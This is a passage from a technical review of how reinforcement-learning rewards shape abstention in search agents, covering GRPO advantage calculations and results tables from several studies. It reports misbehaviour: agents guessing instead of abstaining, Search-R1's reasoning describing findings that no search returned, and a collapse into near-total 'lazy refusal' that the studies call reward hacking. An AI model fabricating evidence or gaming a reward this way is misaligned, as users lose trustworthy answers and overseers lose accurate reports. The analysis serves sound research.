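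This question asks for a birthplace, but its reference answer is "Italian". The agent could have earned a point only by giving a nationality, so some questions that count as answerable aren't answerable in any useful sense.

### Which prompts allowed abstention

Several published agents never or almost never abstain, but this means little if the prompt never mentioned abstaining. The table compares agents built on Qwen2.5-7B models. Liu and colleagues tested the agents in the first five rows, and Zhang and colleagues tested those in the last two. The ReSearch figure with the instruction comes from the 80-question comparison, and the others come from larger test sets.

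| Agent | Did the prompt allow abstention? | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no search training | No | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no search training | Yes | about 20% |
| Search-R1 | No | 0% |
| ReSearch | No | 0% |
| ReSearch | Yes | 3.75% |
| Binary reward, trained from scratch | Yes | 0.5% |
| Binary reward, after a cold start | Yes | 0.2% |

When Liu and colleagues tested Search-R1 and ReSearch on 725 questions with their original prompts, neither agent ever abstained. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no search training, also never abstained when given an ordinary search prompt, so the trained agents' results are no evidence that training changed how often they abstain.

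The agents that Zhang and colleagues trained are better evidence, because their prompt twice offers the option of replying "not enough information". The agents almost never used it. The earlier pair, which abstained on 1.7% and 1.2% of questions, came from separate runs with what should have been an equivalent reward. The difference between the two pairs gives a rough idea of how much abstention rates vary between sets of runs.

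For the agent with a cold start, though, the reward didn't cause the low abstention rate. In the cold start, the model learned to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a larger model, GPT-oss-120b, which taught it to finish every search with an answer. After the cold start and before any reinforcement learning, it abstained on 0.0% of questions. The later 0.2% shows only that reinforcement learning with a binary reward didn't restore abstention, as expected, since training can't reinforce a response the agent never tries.

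For the agent trained from scratch, the paper doesn't report how often the starting model abstained. The rate was above zero, because in other runs from the same model, Zhang and colleagues gave abstentions a small credit and the agent learned to abstain almost every time. It could learn this only if the starting model already abstained occasionally under the same prompt. But the starting rate could have been 20% or 2%, so we don't know how far it dropped.

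### The honest answer in DeepResearcher

Zheng and colleagues seem to have observed the opposite, since they count honesty about failed searches among the behaviours that emerged in training. Their evidence is a single example, in which the agent recognises that it hasn't found the answer and declines to give one. They don't report how often this happens, or how often the starting model did it. They acknowledge that their metrics don't capture it, and even the language model they used as a judge could label a response only "correct" or "incorrect".

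One example of abstention is compatible with a very low abstention rate. Zheng and colleagues tested the agent on 512 questions from each of six question sets and 125 from a seventh, or 3,197 in total. If it had abstained on 1% of them, they would have had about 32 examples to choose from. At 0.2%, the lowest rate in the table for a prompt that allowed abstention, they would still have had about six.

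So both observations can be true. DeepResearcher started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Liu and colleagues also used as their "before" model. A good example of abstaining could come from whatever readiness to abstain that model kept after training.

Some evidence also supports the view that honesty emerged. DeepResearcher's prompt doesn't offer abstention as an option, so the agent in the displayed case volunteered it. When Liu and colleagues gave the untrained model 725 questions under an ordinary prompt, it never abstained. But they used a different prompt and a fixed copy of Wikipedia, whereas DeepResearcher searches the live web, where a search may fail more obviously. The untrained model might also have declined to answer in that situation. A fair test would run the untrained model on the same 3,197 questions with DeepResearcher's prompt and tools, then compare how often the trained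 and untrained models abstain.

Training might also make abstentions both rarer and better founded. Zheng and colleagues found that the agent made more tool calls as training went on, and "not found" is more credible after eight searches than after one. An abstention rate can't show whether abstentions have become better founded. That would require measuring how often the agent abstains on questions it would otherwise get wrong, which Zheng and colleagues don't report.

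### Larger and commercial agents

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) compared Search-R1 with some larger agents, which they did not train further: two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and three commercial models from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

They used 257 questions from Natural Questions (NQ) and 300 from HotpotQA. For each question, they deleted every passage of the Wikipedia articles that supported the answer, and any other passage containing the answer's text. The search tool still returned its usual number of passages, so the agent had no sign that its search had failed. It could be right only by remembering the answer or guessing it. The table gives abstention rates with the ordinary set-up and with an added instruction to answer "unknown" when no evidence supports an answer.

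| Agent | NQ | NQ, with instruction | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.0% | not tested | 0.0% | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2% | 19.5% | 12.3% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4% | 33.5% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 24.9% | 40.7% | 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% | 21.4% | 2.0% | 20.0% |

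Search-R1 had its own prompt, which doesn't mention abstaining, so its abstention rates of zero have the same weakness as the earlier ones. But Chandradevan and colleagues also tried a search tool that returned no passages, only a message that it had found nothing reliable and a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown". With this tool, Qwen3-8B abstained on 95% of NQ questions and 99% of HotpotQA questions, while Search-R1 abstained on 5% and 4%.

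When the message left out the suggestion, Search-R1 searched more and then answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong answers there, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. Chandradevan and colleagues link this to Search-R1's exact-match reward. The training experiments fit that explanation, but Chandradevan and colleagues didn't run the same test on the model Search-R1 was trained from.

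Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained almost as rarely as Search-R1 in the ordinary set-up, but answered correctly far more often. Without evidence, Search-R1 got 5% of the NQ questions and 3% of the HotpotQA questions right. Opus 5.5 got 42% and 41% right, apparently from parametric knowledge, and 53% and 50% wrong. The scoring compares text strings and sometimes rejects a correct answer, so the true error rates are probably somewhat lower. Sonnet 5.5 got 35% and 28% right and ended without an answer on another 29% and 22%, which the study counts separately from abstaining.

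An agent that can answer four questions in ten from memory gives up a lot of accuracy if it abstains whenever its search fails. On NQ, the instruction, which asked for supporting evidence, raised Opus 5.5's abstention rate by 21 points. Its correct answers fell by 19 points and its wrong answers by only 2. The model was following the instruction, but most of the answers it withheld would have been right. The tradeoff was a little better on HotpotQA, where correct answers fell by 12 points and wrong answers by 6.

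The study doesn't report the rewards Anthropic used to train the Claude models, so it can't explain their low abstention rates. An outcome-only reward would tend to produce rates like those of Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, but so would a good memory combined with a general preference for giving users an answer. The developer alone doesn't explain the rates either, since Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 abstained on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know the reward used in training and the model's abstention rate beforehand, as Yang and colleagues did for their 7-billion-parameter model.

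## Fixed credit for "not found" and fixed penalties for wrong answers

Outcome-only rewards encourage guessing because an abstention and a wrong answer earn the same reward. The simplest remedy is to give some credit for abstaining or to penalize wrong answers. The designs below use the same credit or penalty for every question.

### The break-even confidence

Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention $r$ and a wrong answer $w$, with $w < r < 1$. If the agent's best candidate answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected rewards are

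$$\mathbb{E}[\text{answer}] = p + (1-p)\,w, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{abstain}] = r$$

Setting the two equal and solving for $p$ gives the break-even confidence:

$$p^* = \frac{r - w}{1 - w}$$

An agent that maximises its expected reward answers when $p$ is above $p^*$ and abstains when it is below.

| Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 5% |
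| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 80% |

The hypothetical agent with 100 questions had 20 hard ones on which a guess was right 10% of the time. With a credit of 0.05 for "not found", the agent still gets a higher average reward by guessing on those 20 (0.52) than by abstaining (0.51). With a credit of 0.2, abstaining gives the higher average, 0.54 compared with 0.52.

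Credit for "not found" also weakens the incentive to keep searching. In the earlier example, a second search found the answer 40% of the time, and the agent was then right in 90% of cases. Suppose it abstains whenever the second search fails. With a credit of 0.5, abstaining immediately earns 0.5, while searching again earns $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.66$. The second search therefore adds 0.16, and with a credit of 0.8 it adds only 0.04. An ideal agent would still search again in both cases, but an agent still learning to search benefits much less from doing so when the credit is high.

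### A credit and a penalty can be the same reward

Under GRPO, giving credit for "not found" can have the same effect as penalising wrong answers. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Adding a constant to every reward shifts the mean by the same amount, and multiplying every reward by a positive number scales the standard deviation by the same factor, so neither changes the normalised rewards.

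Start with the rewards $(1, r, 0)$ for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. Subtract $r$ from each, then divide by $1-r$:

$$(1,\; r,\; 0) \;\rightarrow\; (1-r,\; 0,\; -r) \;\rightarrow\; \left(1,\; 0,\; -\frac{r}{1-r}\right)$$

A credit of 0.5 is therefore equivalent to a penalty of −1, a credit of 0.2 to a penalty of −0.25, and a credit of 0.8 to a penalty of −4. For example, in a group of eight with two correct answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers, either the 0.5 credit or the −1 penalty gives advantages of +1.51 for a correct answer, +0.30 for an abstention and −0.90 for a wrong answer.

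The same steps turn any three-valued reward into one that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and $p^*$ for abstaining. Two such rewards can therefore be compared under GRPO by their break-even confidence alone. An abstention gets a positive advantage when the share of correct answers among the rollouts that answered is below $p^*$. In the example, two of the six rollouts that answered were correct, which is below the break-even confidence of 50%, so training reinforced abstaining despite the two correct answers.

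The equivalence fails if the reward has a fourth value that doesn't change with the others. Suppose malformed responses get −1, as in DeepResearcher. To convert a credit of 0.5 into a penalty of −1, the format penalty would have to drop to −3. If it stays at −1, a malformed response gets the same reward as a wrong answer. In a group with seven wrong answers and one malformed response, the credit version gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.38 and the malformed response −2.65, while the penalty version gives all eight the same reward and so provides no signal.

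Partial credit causes a similar problem. An answer with an F1 score of 0.5 would have to score 0 in the penalty version, so a developer can't just subtract 1 from the scores of answers with no matching words and leave the other scores unchanged.

The equivalence also requires dividing by the standard deviation, which Tongyi DeepResearch does not do. Without that division, the −1 penalty produces advantages twice as large as the 0.5 credit does, so the penalty for drifting from the starting model restrains the agent half as much.

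### Three-valued rewards without a search tool

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so the break-even confidence was 50%. The models answered either from memory or from the results of a single search, run by a program rather than by the models, with the question as the query. For CRAG, the training set, these results included up to 50 web pages per question. The researchers prompted the models to answer "I don't know" if uncertain and used a larger language model to judge the answers.

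For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including abstentions. The table gives averages over four test sets (CRAG, NQ, HotpotQA and MuSiQue) with documents supplied. The abstention rates were calculated by subtraction.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
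| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Binary reward | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Three-valued reward | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

The two trained versions of each model differ in how the reward treats abstention, so their results are further evidence that the reward itself can remove or preserve abstention. Compared with the binary reward, the three-valued reward cut wrong answers by 29 points for Llama and 36 for Qwen, and correct answers by 8 and 10 points respectively. Roughly four in five of the added abstentions therefore replaced wrong answers.

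Accuracy fell more on MuSiQue's multi-hop questions, where Qwen abstained 83% of the time and answered 8.4% correctly, compared with 22.8% under the binary reward. These models could not search again after the first results. A search agent might have found some of the missing facts, so the MuSiQue results are weak evidence of how often it would abstain.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, using Llama, which they tested on CRAG with documents supplied. Their results follow the order the formula predicts. Missing figures in the table are again calculated by subtraction or addition.

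| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (binary) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Accuracy falls by less than 3 points over the first 15 points of abstention. It falls by 6 over the last 10, because a break-even confidence of 75% makes the model withhold answers that are more likely than not to be right. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but they judge this by correct answers minus wrong answers, which is the average reward under that same setting.

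The paper explains its results by sorting groups of responses into two kinds. In groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining became more common during training. In groups with an abstention and at least one correct answer, it became less common, and the paper describes these groups as penalising abstention. That description is too broad, because under the paper's reward an abstention gets a negative advantage only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones. For example, in a group with one correct answer, six wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is about +0.90.

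The method for recognising correct answers also affects how often a model abstains. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judging model with simple rules, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. Some CRAG reference answers are whole sentences, such as one stating that Lizzo has never won a particular Grammy, and a strict rule would reject the reply "0" that the judging model accepted. If training scores most correct answers as wrong, abstaining is the best policy, which is enough to explain this result.

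Questions with two options are a harder test, because under this reward a random guess earns as much on average as abstaining. On CRAG's comparison questions, wrong answers still fell from 39.8% to 16.5%. Most of the drop came from more correct answers, since abstention rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%.

The largest model they trained, Llama3.3-70B-Instruct, has 70 billion parameters, compared with 14 billion for the largest search agents in the direct experiments. Its wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, averaged over the four sets, and its accuracy stayed near 51%. They don't report results for this model trained with a binary reward, so we don't know how much accuracy that reward would have added.

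In *BARREL*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) used a similar reward for models that answer entirely from memory. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention −0.5 and a wrong answer −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 25%. Before reinforcement learning, the models had supervised training on examples that GPT-4 wrote. For questions the model could answer, the examples set out alternatives and then confirmed the right answer. For the others, they listed several candidates, noted that none had good evidence and ended with "I don't know".

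After both stages, Qwen3-8B answered 50.5% of 3,000 test questions correctly and abstained on 29.9%. The same model trained by GRPO without credit for abstaining answered 50.6% correctly and abstained on 0.2%. BARREL thus cut wrong answers from about 49% to 20% with almost no loss of accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, wrong answers fell from about 53% to 30%, but accuracy also fell, from 47.2% to 40.7%. The comparison models had no supervised stage, so these differences can't be attributed to the reward alone.

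Yang, Tu and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward in another run. They started from a model that had learned to abstain in the supervised stage, then scored abstentions the same as wrong answers. After this training, the model almost never abstained. Setting the reward for abstaining too high made the model abstain excessively.

They also found that the reward was not enough without the supervised stage. One likely reason is that their starting models abstained on fewer than 1% of questions with an ordinary prompt and about 3% to 5% with a prompt that encouraged abstaining, which left GRPO few abstentions to reinforce.

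### Fixed credit for agents that search

Zhang and colleagues tested fixed credits on agents that write their own queries, as a baseline for their method, AWA-RL, which gives each question a different credit. The agents started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could take up to 20 turns with a Wikipedia search tool, and trained on 5,000 multi-hop questions. Wrong answers earned 0. The table gives averages over 1,000 test questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, with wrong answers calculated by subtraction.

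| Starting point | Credit | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% |
| From scratch | 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| From scratch | 0.1 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| From scratch | 0.2 | 0.0% | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| Cold start | 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Cold start | 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Cold start | 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| Cold start | 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% |
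| Cold start | 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% |

With a cold start, fixed credit worked much as it did for the models without a search tool. Raising the credit from 0 to 0.2 increased abstention by about 23 points and reduced accuracy by about 6, so roughly 28% of the withheld answers would have been right. Larger credits increased abstention and reduced accuracy further. Raising the credit from 0.6 to 0.8 increased abstention by only 2 points, and more than half of the added abstentions replaced correct answers. These are differences between separate training runs, so the smaller ones could be noise.

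A fixed credit sets one threshold for all questions, but the agent didn't apply it evenly. With a credit of 0.8, the agent should answer only when it is at least 80% confident. Its precision was 83.5% on HotpotQA but only 57% on MuSiQue, so it still answered far too many of the harder questions. With a credit of 0.2, it abstained on 40% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions but only 19.5% of MuSiQue questions, even though its accuracy without any credit had been much lower on MuSiQue.

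When the agent was trained from scratch, even a credit of 0.05 for "not found" destroyed its ability to answer. Zhang and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the agent found a way to collect reward without doing the task. They suggest that models drift towards "lazy refusal" because refusing is easier than carrying out a multi-step search.

Liu and colleagues got a milder result when they gave every abstention a fixed credit of 0.5. This was an ablation, a test that removes part of a method to measure what that part contributes. Their full method, BAPO, gives the credit only when every attempt at a question fails. They trained the agent from scratch; it had 3 billion parameters and ran its own searches.

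| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy | Precision | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 45.1% | 0% |
| 0.5, always | 30.6% | 62.4% | 53.1% |
| 0.5 under BAPO's conditions | 44.8% | 52.8% | 16.8% |

The unconditional credit lowered accuracy by 14.5 points compared with no credit, but it reduced wrong answers from about 55% to 16%. Liu and colleagues describe the agent as extremely over-conservative. However, much of its abstention was justified under its reward. With a credit of 0.5, an agent earns more on average by withholding any answer it is less than 50% sure of, and an agent that is right 45% of the time will have many such answers. If each correct answer counts as 1, the abstaining agent's average reward is about 0.57, compared with 0.45 for the agent that always answers. The developers may have wanted a lower confidence threshold for answering.

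Liu and colleagues say this test simulates the setting in BARREL, but BARREL's rewards are equivalent to a credit of 0.25, half the credit used in the test. They also use F1 as the correctness reward, which can fall between 0 and 1, so the 50% threshold is only approximate. If wrong answers earn 0.2 on average from partial matches, the break-even confidence falls to 37.5%.

### How a small credit can lead to near-total abstention

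The break-even confidence can't explain why Zhang and colleagues' agent collapsed into always abstaining. With a credit of 0.05, always abstaining earns an average of 0.05, while the agent trained with no credit would have earned about 0.49 under the same rule. The collapsed agent therefore gave up roughly nine-tenths of that reward.

The reverse happened with a cold start and a credit of 0.8. The trained agent still answered more than half of the test questions, although its average reward was about 0.78 and always abstaining would have earned slightly more. This is probably because of how GRPO turns rewards into advantages, but that explanation is inferred from the formula, and none of these papers tested it.

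Take a group of eight with seven wrong answers and one abstention that earns $r$. The mean is $r/8$ and the standard deviation is $r\sqrt{7}/8$, so the abstention's advantage is

$$A_{\text{abstain}} = \frac{r - r/8}{r\sqrt{7}/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx +2.65$$

The credit cancels out. Whether it is 0.5, 0.05 or 0.001, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65, as much as a lone correct answer would get, and each wrong answer gets −0.38. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which would matter only for extremely small credits.)

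This applies to Zhang and colleagues' agents because, according to their appendix, they normalise the final-answer reward by itself within each group before combining it with two citation scores. In their groups of 16, a lone abstention among wrong answers gets +3.87.

When a group contains a correct answer, the small credit works as intended, but its effect is weak. If one of the 16 rollouts is correct, one abstains for a credit of 0.05 and 14 are wrong, the abstention's advantage is about −0.06. It would take about 60 such groups to cancel the effect of one group without a correct answer. Groups in which every answer is wrong therefore have far too much influence, even though each advantage has the right sign. If one rollout in each group abstains, training favours abstention on any question where the agent's answers are right less than about 16% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

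The threshold rises further as abstention spreads. In a group with 15 abstentions and one answer, the answer's advantage is +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, again regardless of the credit for abstaining. Training then reinforces answering only if the agent is right more than half the time. On a question it would get right 40% of the time, the average advantage of answering is −0.77, even though answering earns eight times as much reward on average as abstaining.

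An agent that almost always abstains has little chance of recovering. At an abstention rate of 99.9%, about 98% of groups of 16 contain only abstentions and so provide no signal. An agent that collapses into abstention early may also never learn to search well enough to be right half the time.

The same calculation may explain why a cold start helped. The cold-started agent never abstained at first, so few groups could reinforce abstention. Its average accuracy on the test questions before reinforcement learning was also 53%, above the 50% threshold. That threshold applies to large credits too, which may be why the agent with a credit of 0.8 didn't collapse. On questions it got right 60% of the time, an answer in a group otherwise full of abstentions would still have been reinforced.

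But dividing by the standard deviation can't be the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also divided by it, also trained without a cold start, and used the equivalent of a 0.5 credit, which favours abstention at least as strongly as 0.05 in every group. Their models didn't collapse. Several differences might explain this:

- Wei and colleagues' models received their documents and didn't have to learn to search, so correct answers were probably common from the start.
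- Liu and colleagues' F1 reward gave some wrong answers partial credit, which reduced the advantage of abstaining.
- Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, while Wei and colleagues kept it, with a small coefficient of 0.001.

The citation scores make the collapse harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues weight the normalised answer reward by 2 and the normalised score for citing necessary evidence by 3. Suppose 15 wrong answers cite equally useful evidence and one abstention cites none. The abstention gains about 7.7 from the answer reward but loses about 11.6 from the citation score, so training should discourage it. Either the untrained agent's wrong answers seldom cited useful evidence, or its abstentions cited evidence too. One abstention in the paper's appendix cites two documents.

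A direct test would repeat the run from scratch with a credit of 0.05 but without dividing the answer reward by its standard deviation. Abstaining would then have a positive expected advantage only when the agent's chance of being right is below 5%. If the agent still collapsed, the cause would have to be something else, such as the difficulty of learning to search at all.

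## Adding unanswerable questions and abstention examples to the training data

Instead of adding credits or penalties to the reward, a developer can change the training data. The cold start can include example searches that end in "not enough information", so that the agent learns to abstain by imitating them. Or the reinforcement learning questions can include some that have no answer, for which "not found" scores 1. Abstaining on any other question still scores 0.

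### Learning to abstain from examples

Zhang and colleagues tested imitation on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their usual cold start used only successful searches by GPT-oss-120b, but for this test they added searches in which GPT-oss-120b refused to answer. The table gives averages over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue before any reinforcement learning. The figures for wrong answers are calculated by subtraction.

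| Share of abstention examples | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.0% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 52.5% | 36.6% | 10.9% |
| 20% | 51.2% | 35.7% | 13.1% |
| 30% | 50.5% | 38.8% | 10.7% |

Tripling the share of abstention examples left the abstention rate at about 11%, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is hard to teach a model its limits through supervised training alone. Still, with 10% of examples ending in abstention, wrong answers fell by 10.4 points and correct answers by only 0.5. The fixed credit of 0.2 raised abstention by 23 points but lowered accuracy by about 6, a larger loss per abstention. Part of that difference may arise because the first abstentions an agent learns are the easiest to get right.

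The agents abstained on 23% to 27% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions but on only 5% to 7% of MuSiQue questions, although MuSiQue was much harder for them. They may have learned to recognise one kind of failed search that is common in 2WikiMultiHopQA, without learning to estimate their own chance of being right.

Zhang and colleagues don't report what happens when reinforcement learning follows this mixed cold start. With a binary reward, the abstentions would probably disappear, as they did in the BARREL run that scored abstentions the same as wrong answers. A developer could instead add the examples after reinforcement learning, but Zhang and colleagues warn that this order often damages the agent's ability to search and reason.

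### Reliable RFT

Liu and colleagues took their abstention examples from the model's own attempts. Their comparison method, Reliable RFT, is a form of rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which a model attempts each question several times and is then trained on selected attempts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct attempted each of 5,000 multi-hop questions eight times, with a prompt that allowed it to answer "I DON'T KNOW". For each question, they kept correct attempts if there were any, and otherwise kept an abstention if the model had produced one.

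The table compares the trained agent with the untrained model under the same kind of prompt. The abstention rates were calculated from the published accuracy and precision.

| Test set | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, Reliable RFT | Precision, untrained | Precision, Reliable RFT | Abstained, untrained | Abstained, Reliable RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 52.5% | 24.5% | 62.1% | 68.0% | 16% | 64% |
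| MuSiQue | 21.0% | 11.0% | 30.0% | 36.6% | 30% | 70% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 35.5% | 14.5% | 45.5% | 48.2% | 22% | 70% |
| Bamboogle | 47.2% | 36.8% | 50.8% | 56.0% | 7% | 34% |

On HotpotQA, precision reached 68.0%, the highest of any method Liu and colleagues tested there, but accuracy fell to 24.5%. More than half of the added abstentions replaced correct answers. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy fell 27 points compared with an ordinary search prompt, but that figure matches only the HotpotQA result. The average loss over the four datasets is 19.5 points.

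Zhang and colleagues' examples produced too few abstentions for their purposes, and Liu and colleagues' produced far too many. The number of abstentions in the data is a likely reason. Liu and colleagues drew on a question set designed to be hard, so the model probably failed all eight attempts on many questions. If the model abstains on 20% of attempts, about 83% of groups of eight contain an abstention to copy. But Liu and colleagues don't report the final mix, and the two experiments also differ in who wrote the examples.

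The selection rule labels an abstention as appropriate because eight attempts failed, but the agent sees only one attempt when it has to decide. If the agent abstains after one poor query and the other seven attempts also fail, that abstention goes into the training set, and the agent learns to copy both the poor query and the abstention.

### When unanswerable questions change the incentive

Unanswerable questions affect the reward for abstaining through the agent's uncertainty about which kind of question it has. Let $q$ be the probability, given everything the agent has seen so far, that the question has no answer. Let $p$ be the probability that its best candidate is right if the question does have one. With a reward of 1 for the right reply and 0 for anything else,

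$$\mathbb{E}[\text{abstain}] = q, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{answer}] = (1-q)\,p$$

so answering pays only if $p$ is above $q/(1-q)$.

Suppose 20% of the training questions are unanswerable, and the agent's search finds the evidence for half of the others. What the agent learns depends on how well it can tell the two kinds apart, and by what signs:

- If it treats all questions alike, $q$ is always 0.2 and the threshold is 25%. An agent that gets half of the answerable questions right does best to answer everything, and the unanswerable questions change nothing.
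- If it can tell whether its search found the evidence, $q$ is 0 after a successful search and one third after a failed one. A guess after a failed search then has to be right more than half the time to be worth making, while well-supported answers face no threshold at all.
- If it can recognise unanswerable questions from their wording, it abstains on those. On every other question $q$ is 0, and guessing after a failed search pays as much as it ever did.

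An agent learns the behaviour developers want only if it decides whether to answer or abstain based on the state of its search. The EchoSpec measurements suggest that a 7-billion-parameter model is initially poor at this, since hiding the evidence raised its abstention rate by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Chandradevan and colleagues found that a failed search is hard to notice partly because it still returns passages from which an agent can take an answer. When they deleted the relevant passages, 65% of the agents' wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage that the search had returned instead.

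### Unanswerable questions in AWA-RL's tests

Zhang and colleagues added unanswerable questions to the reinforcement learning data and kept the usual binary reward. They ran this training both from scratch and after the ordinary cold start. All the test questions have answers, so an abstention never counts as correct in the table.

| Starting point | Share unanswerable | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
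|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0% | 47.2% | 52.3% | 0.5% |
| From scratch | 10% | 48.3% | 45.7% | 6.0% |
| From scratch | 20% | 42.5% | 28.2% | 29.3% |
| From scratch | 30% | 30.5% | 17.3% | 52.2% |
| Cold start | 0% | 54.4% | 45.4% | 0.2% |
| Cold start | 10% | 54.5% | 45.4% | 0.1% |
| Cold start | 20% | 55.1% | 44.5% | 0.4% |
| Cold start | 30% | 55.7% | 42.5% | 1.8% |

In training from scratch, a 10% share of added examples cut wrong answers by about 7 percentage points without reducing accuracy. Raising the share from 10% to 20% increased the abstention rate by 23 points, and about a quarter of the new abstentions replaced correct answers. Raising it from 20% to 30% increased the abstention rate by another 23 points, and more than half of those new abstentions replaced correct answers.

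Zhang and colleagues call the result at 30% a collapse into "lazy refusal", but it is much milder than the near-total abstention the same model showed with a small fixed credit for abstaining. The GRPO formula suggests this is because, when one response in a group abstains and the rest are wrong, a fixed credit gives the abstention a large advantage on any question, while a binary reward does so only on unanswerable questions.

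The incentive to abstain also weakens as the agent abstains more often. For questions that the agent can't distinguish from unanswerable ones, the table gives the success rate below which training would favour abstaining. The figures are for groups of 16 and ignore the separate citation scores that Zhang and colleagues used.

| Share unanswerable | One abstention, 15 answers | 15 abstentions, one answer |
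|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 18% | 11% |
| 20% | about 50% | 25% |
| 30% | about 75% | 43% |

While abstention is rare, a 10% share favours abstaining only on very hard questions, but a 30% share favours it even on questions the agent usually gets right. Once abstention is common, the thresholds drop, and correct answers can be favoured again on some questions. Under a small fixed credit, by contrast, the threshold rose as abstention became more common. These figures come from the formula, not a training run, but they fit the order of the results from scratch.

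### Why the cold-started agents kept answering

After the cold start, the model almost never abstained, so training had few abstentions to reinforce. Suppose it abstained in one of every 10,000 attempts, and 1,500 of the 5,000 training questions were unanswerable. With 16 attempts per question in each of five passes, the model would attempt unanswerable questions 120,000 times and abstain about 12 times, unless reinforcing those few abstentions made it abstain more often. The model trained from scratch still abstained often enough for training to have an effect.

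One of Liu and colleagues' runs supports the same conclusion. Their 3-billion-parameter agent got no credit for abstaining in the first stage of training. It ended with an abstention rate of 0.0%, even though it could earn credit for abstaining in the second stage. They conclude that it had lost the ability to abstain and could not relearn it.

Zhang and colleagues say that the cold-started agents ignored the unanswerable questions, but their published results aren't enough to confirm this because they omit abstention rates on those questions. An agent that had learned to recognise unanswerable questions perfectly would also abstain on almost none of the answerable ones. It is more likely that the agents stopped abstaining, but testing them on unseen unanswerable questions would show whether they did.

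The obvious remedy is to combine abstention examples in the cold start with unanswerable questions during reinforcement learning. *Abstain-R1* (2026) does this for models without a search tool. About half of its cold-start questions are unanswerable, and the example replies to those decline to answer, then ask for clarification or name the missing information. The reinforcement learning data includes artificially unanswerable maths problems. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the combination for search agents.

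### Ways to construct unanswerable search questions

Zhang and colleagues describe their added questions only as "inherently unanswerable" and don't explain how they made them, either in the main text or in the appendix on data. This makes the results hard to interpret, because agents may learn different things from different kinds of unanswerable question.

One way to make a question unanswerable is to remove the evidence for its answer. MuSiQue-Full, an extension of MuSiQue, removes the supporting text for one step of a multi-hop question. Chandradevan and colleagues do the same inside a searchable index of 21 million passages. They keep a question only if the intact index returns its supporting passages and no passage in the top 50 contains the answer after those are removed. Each question then has an answerable and an unanswerable version with identical wording.

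*GRACE* (2026) varies its training samples by using several retrievers to generate them, without manual labelling. It then uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to judge whether the evidence is sufficient and to answer or abstain accordingly.

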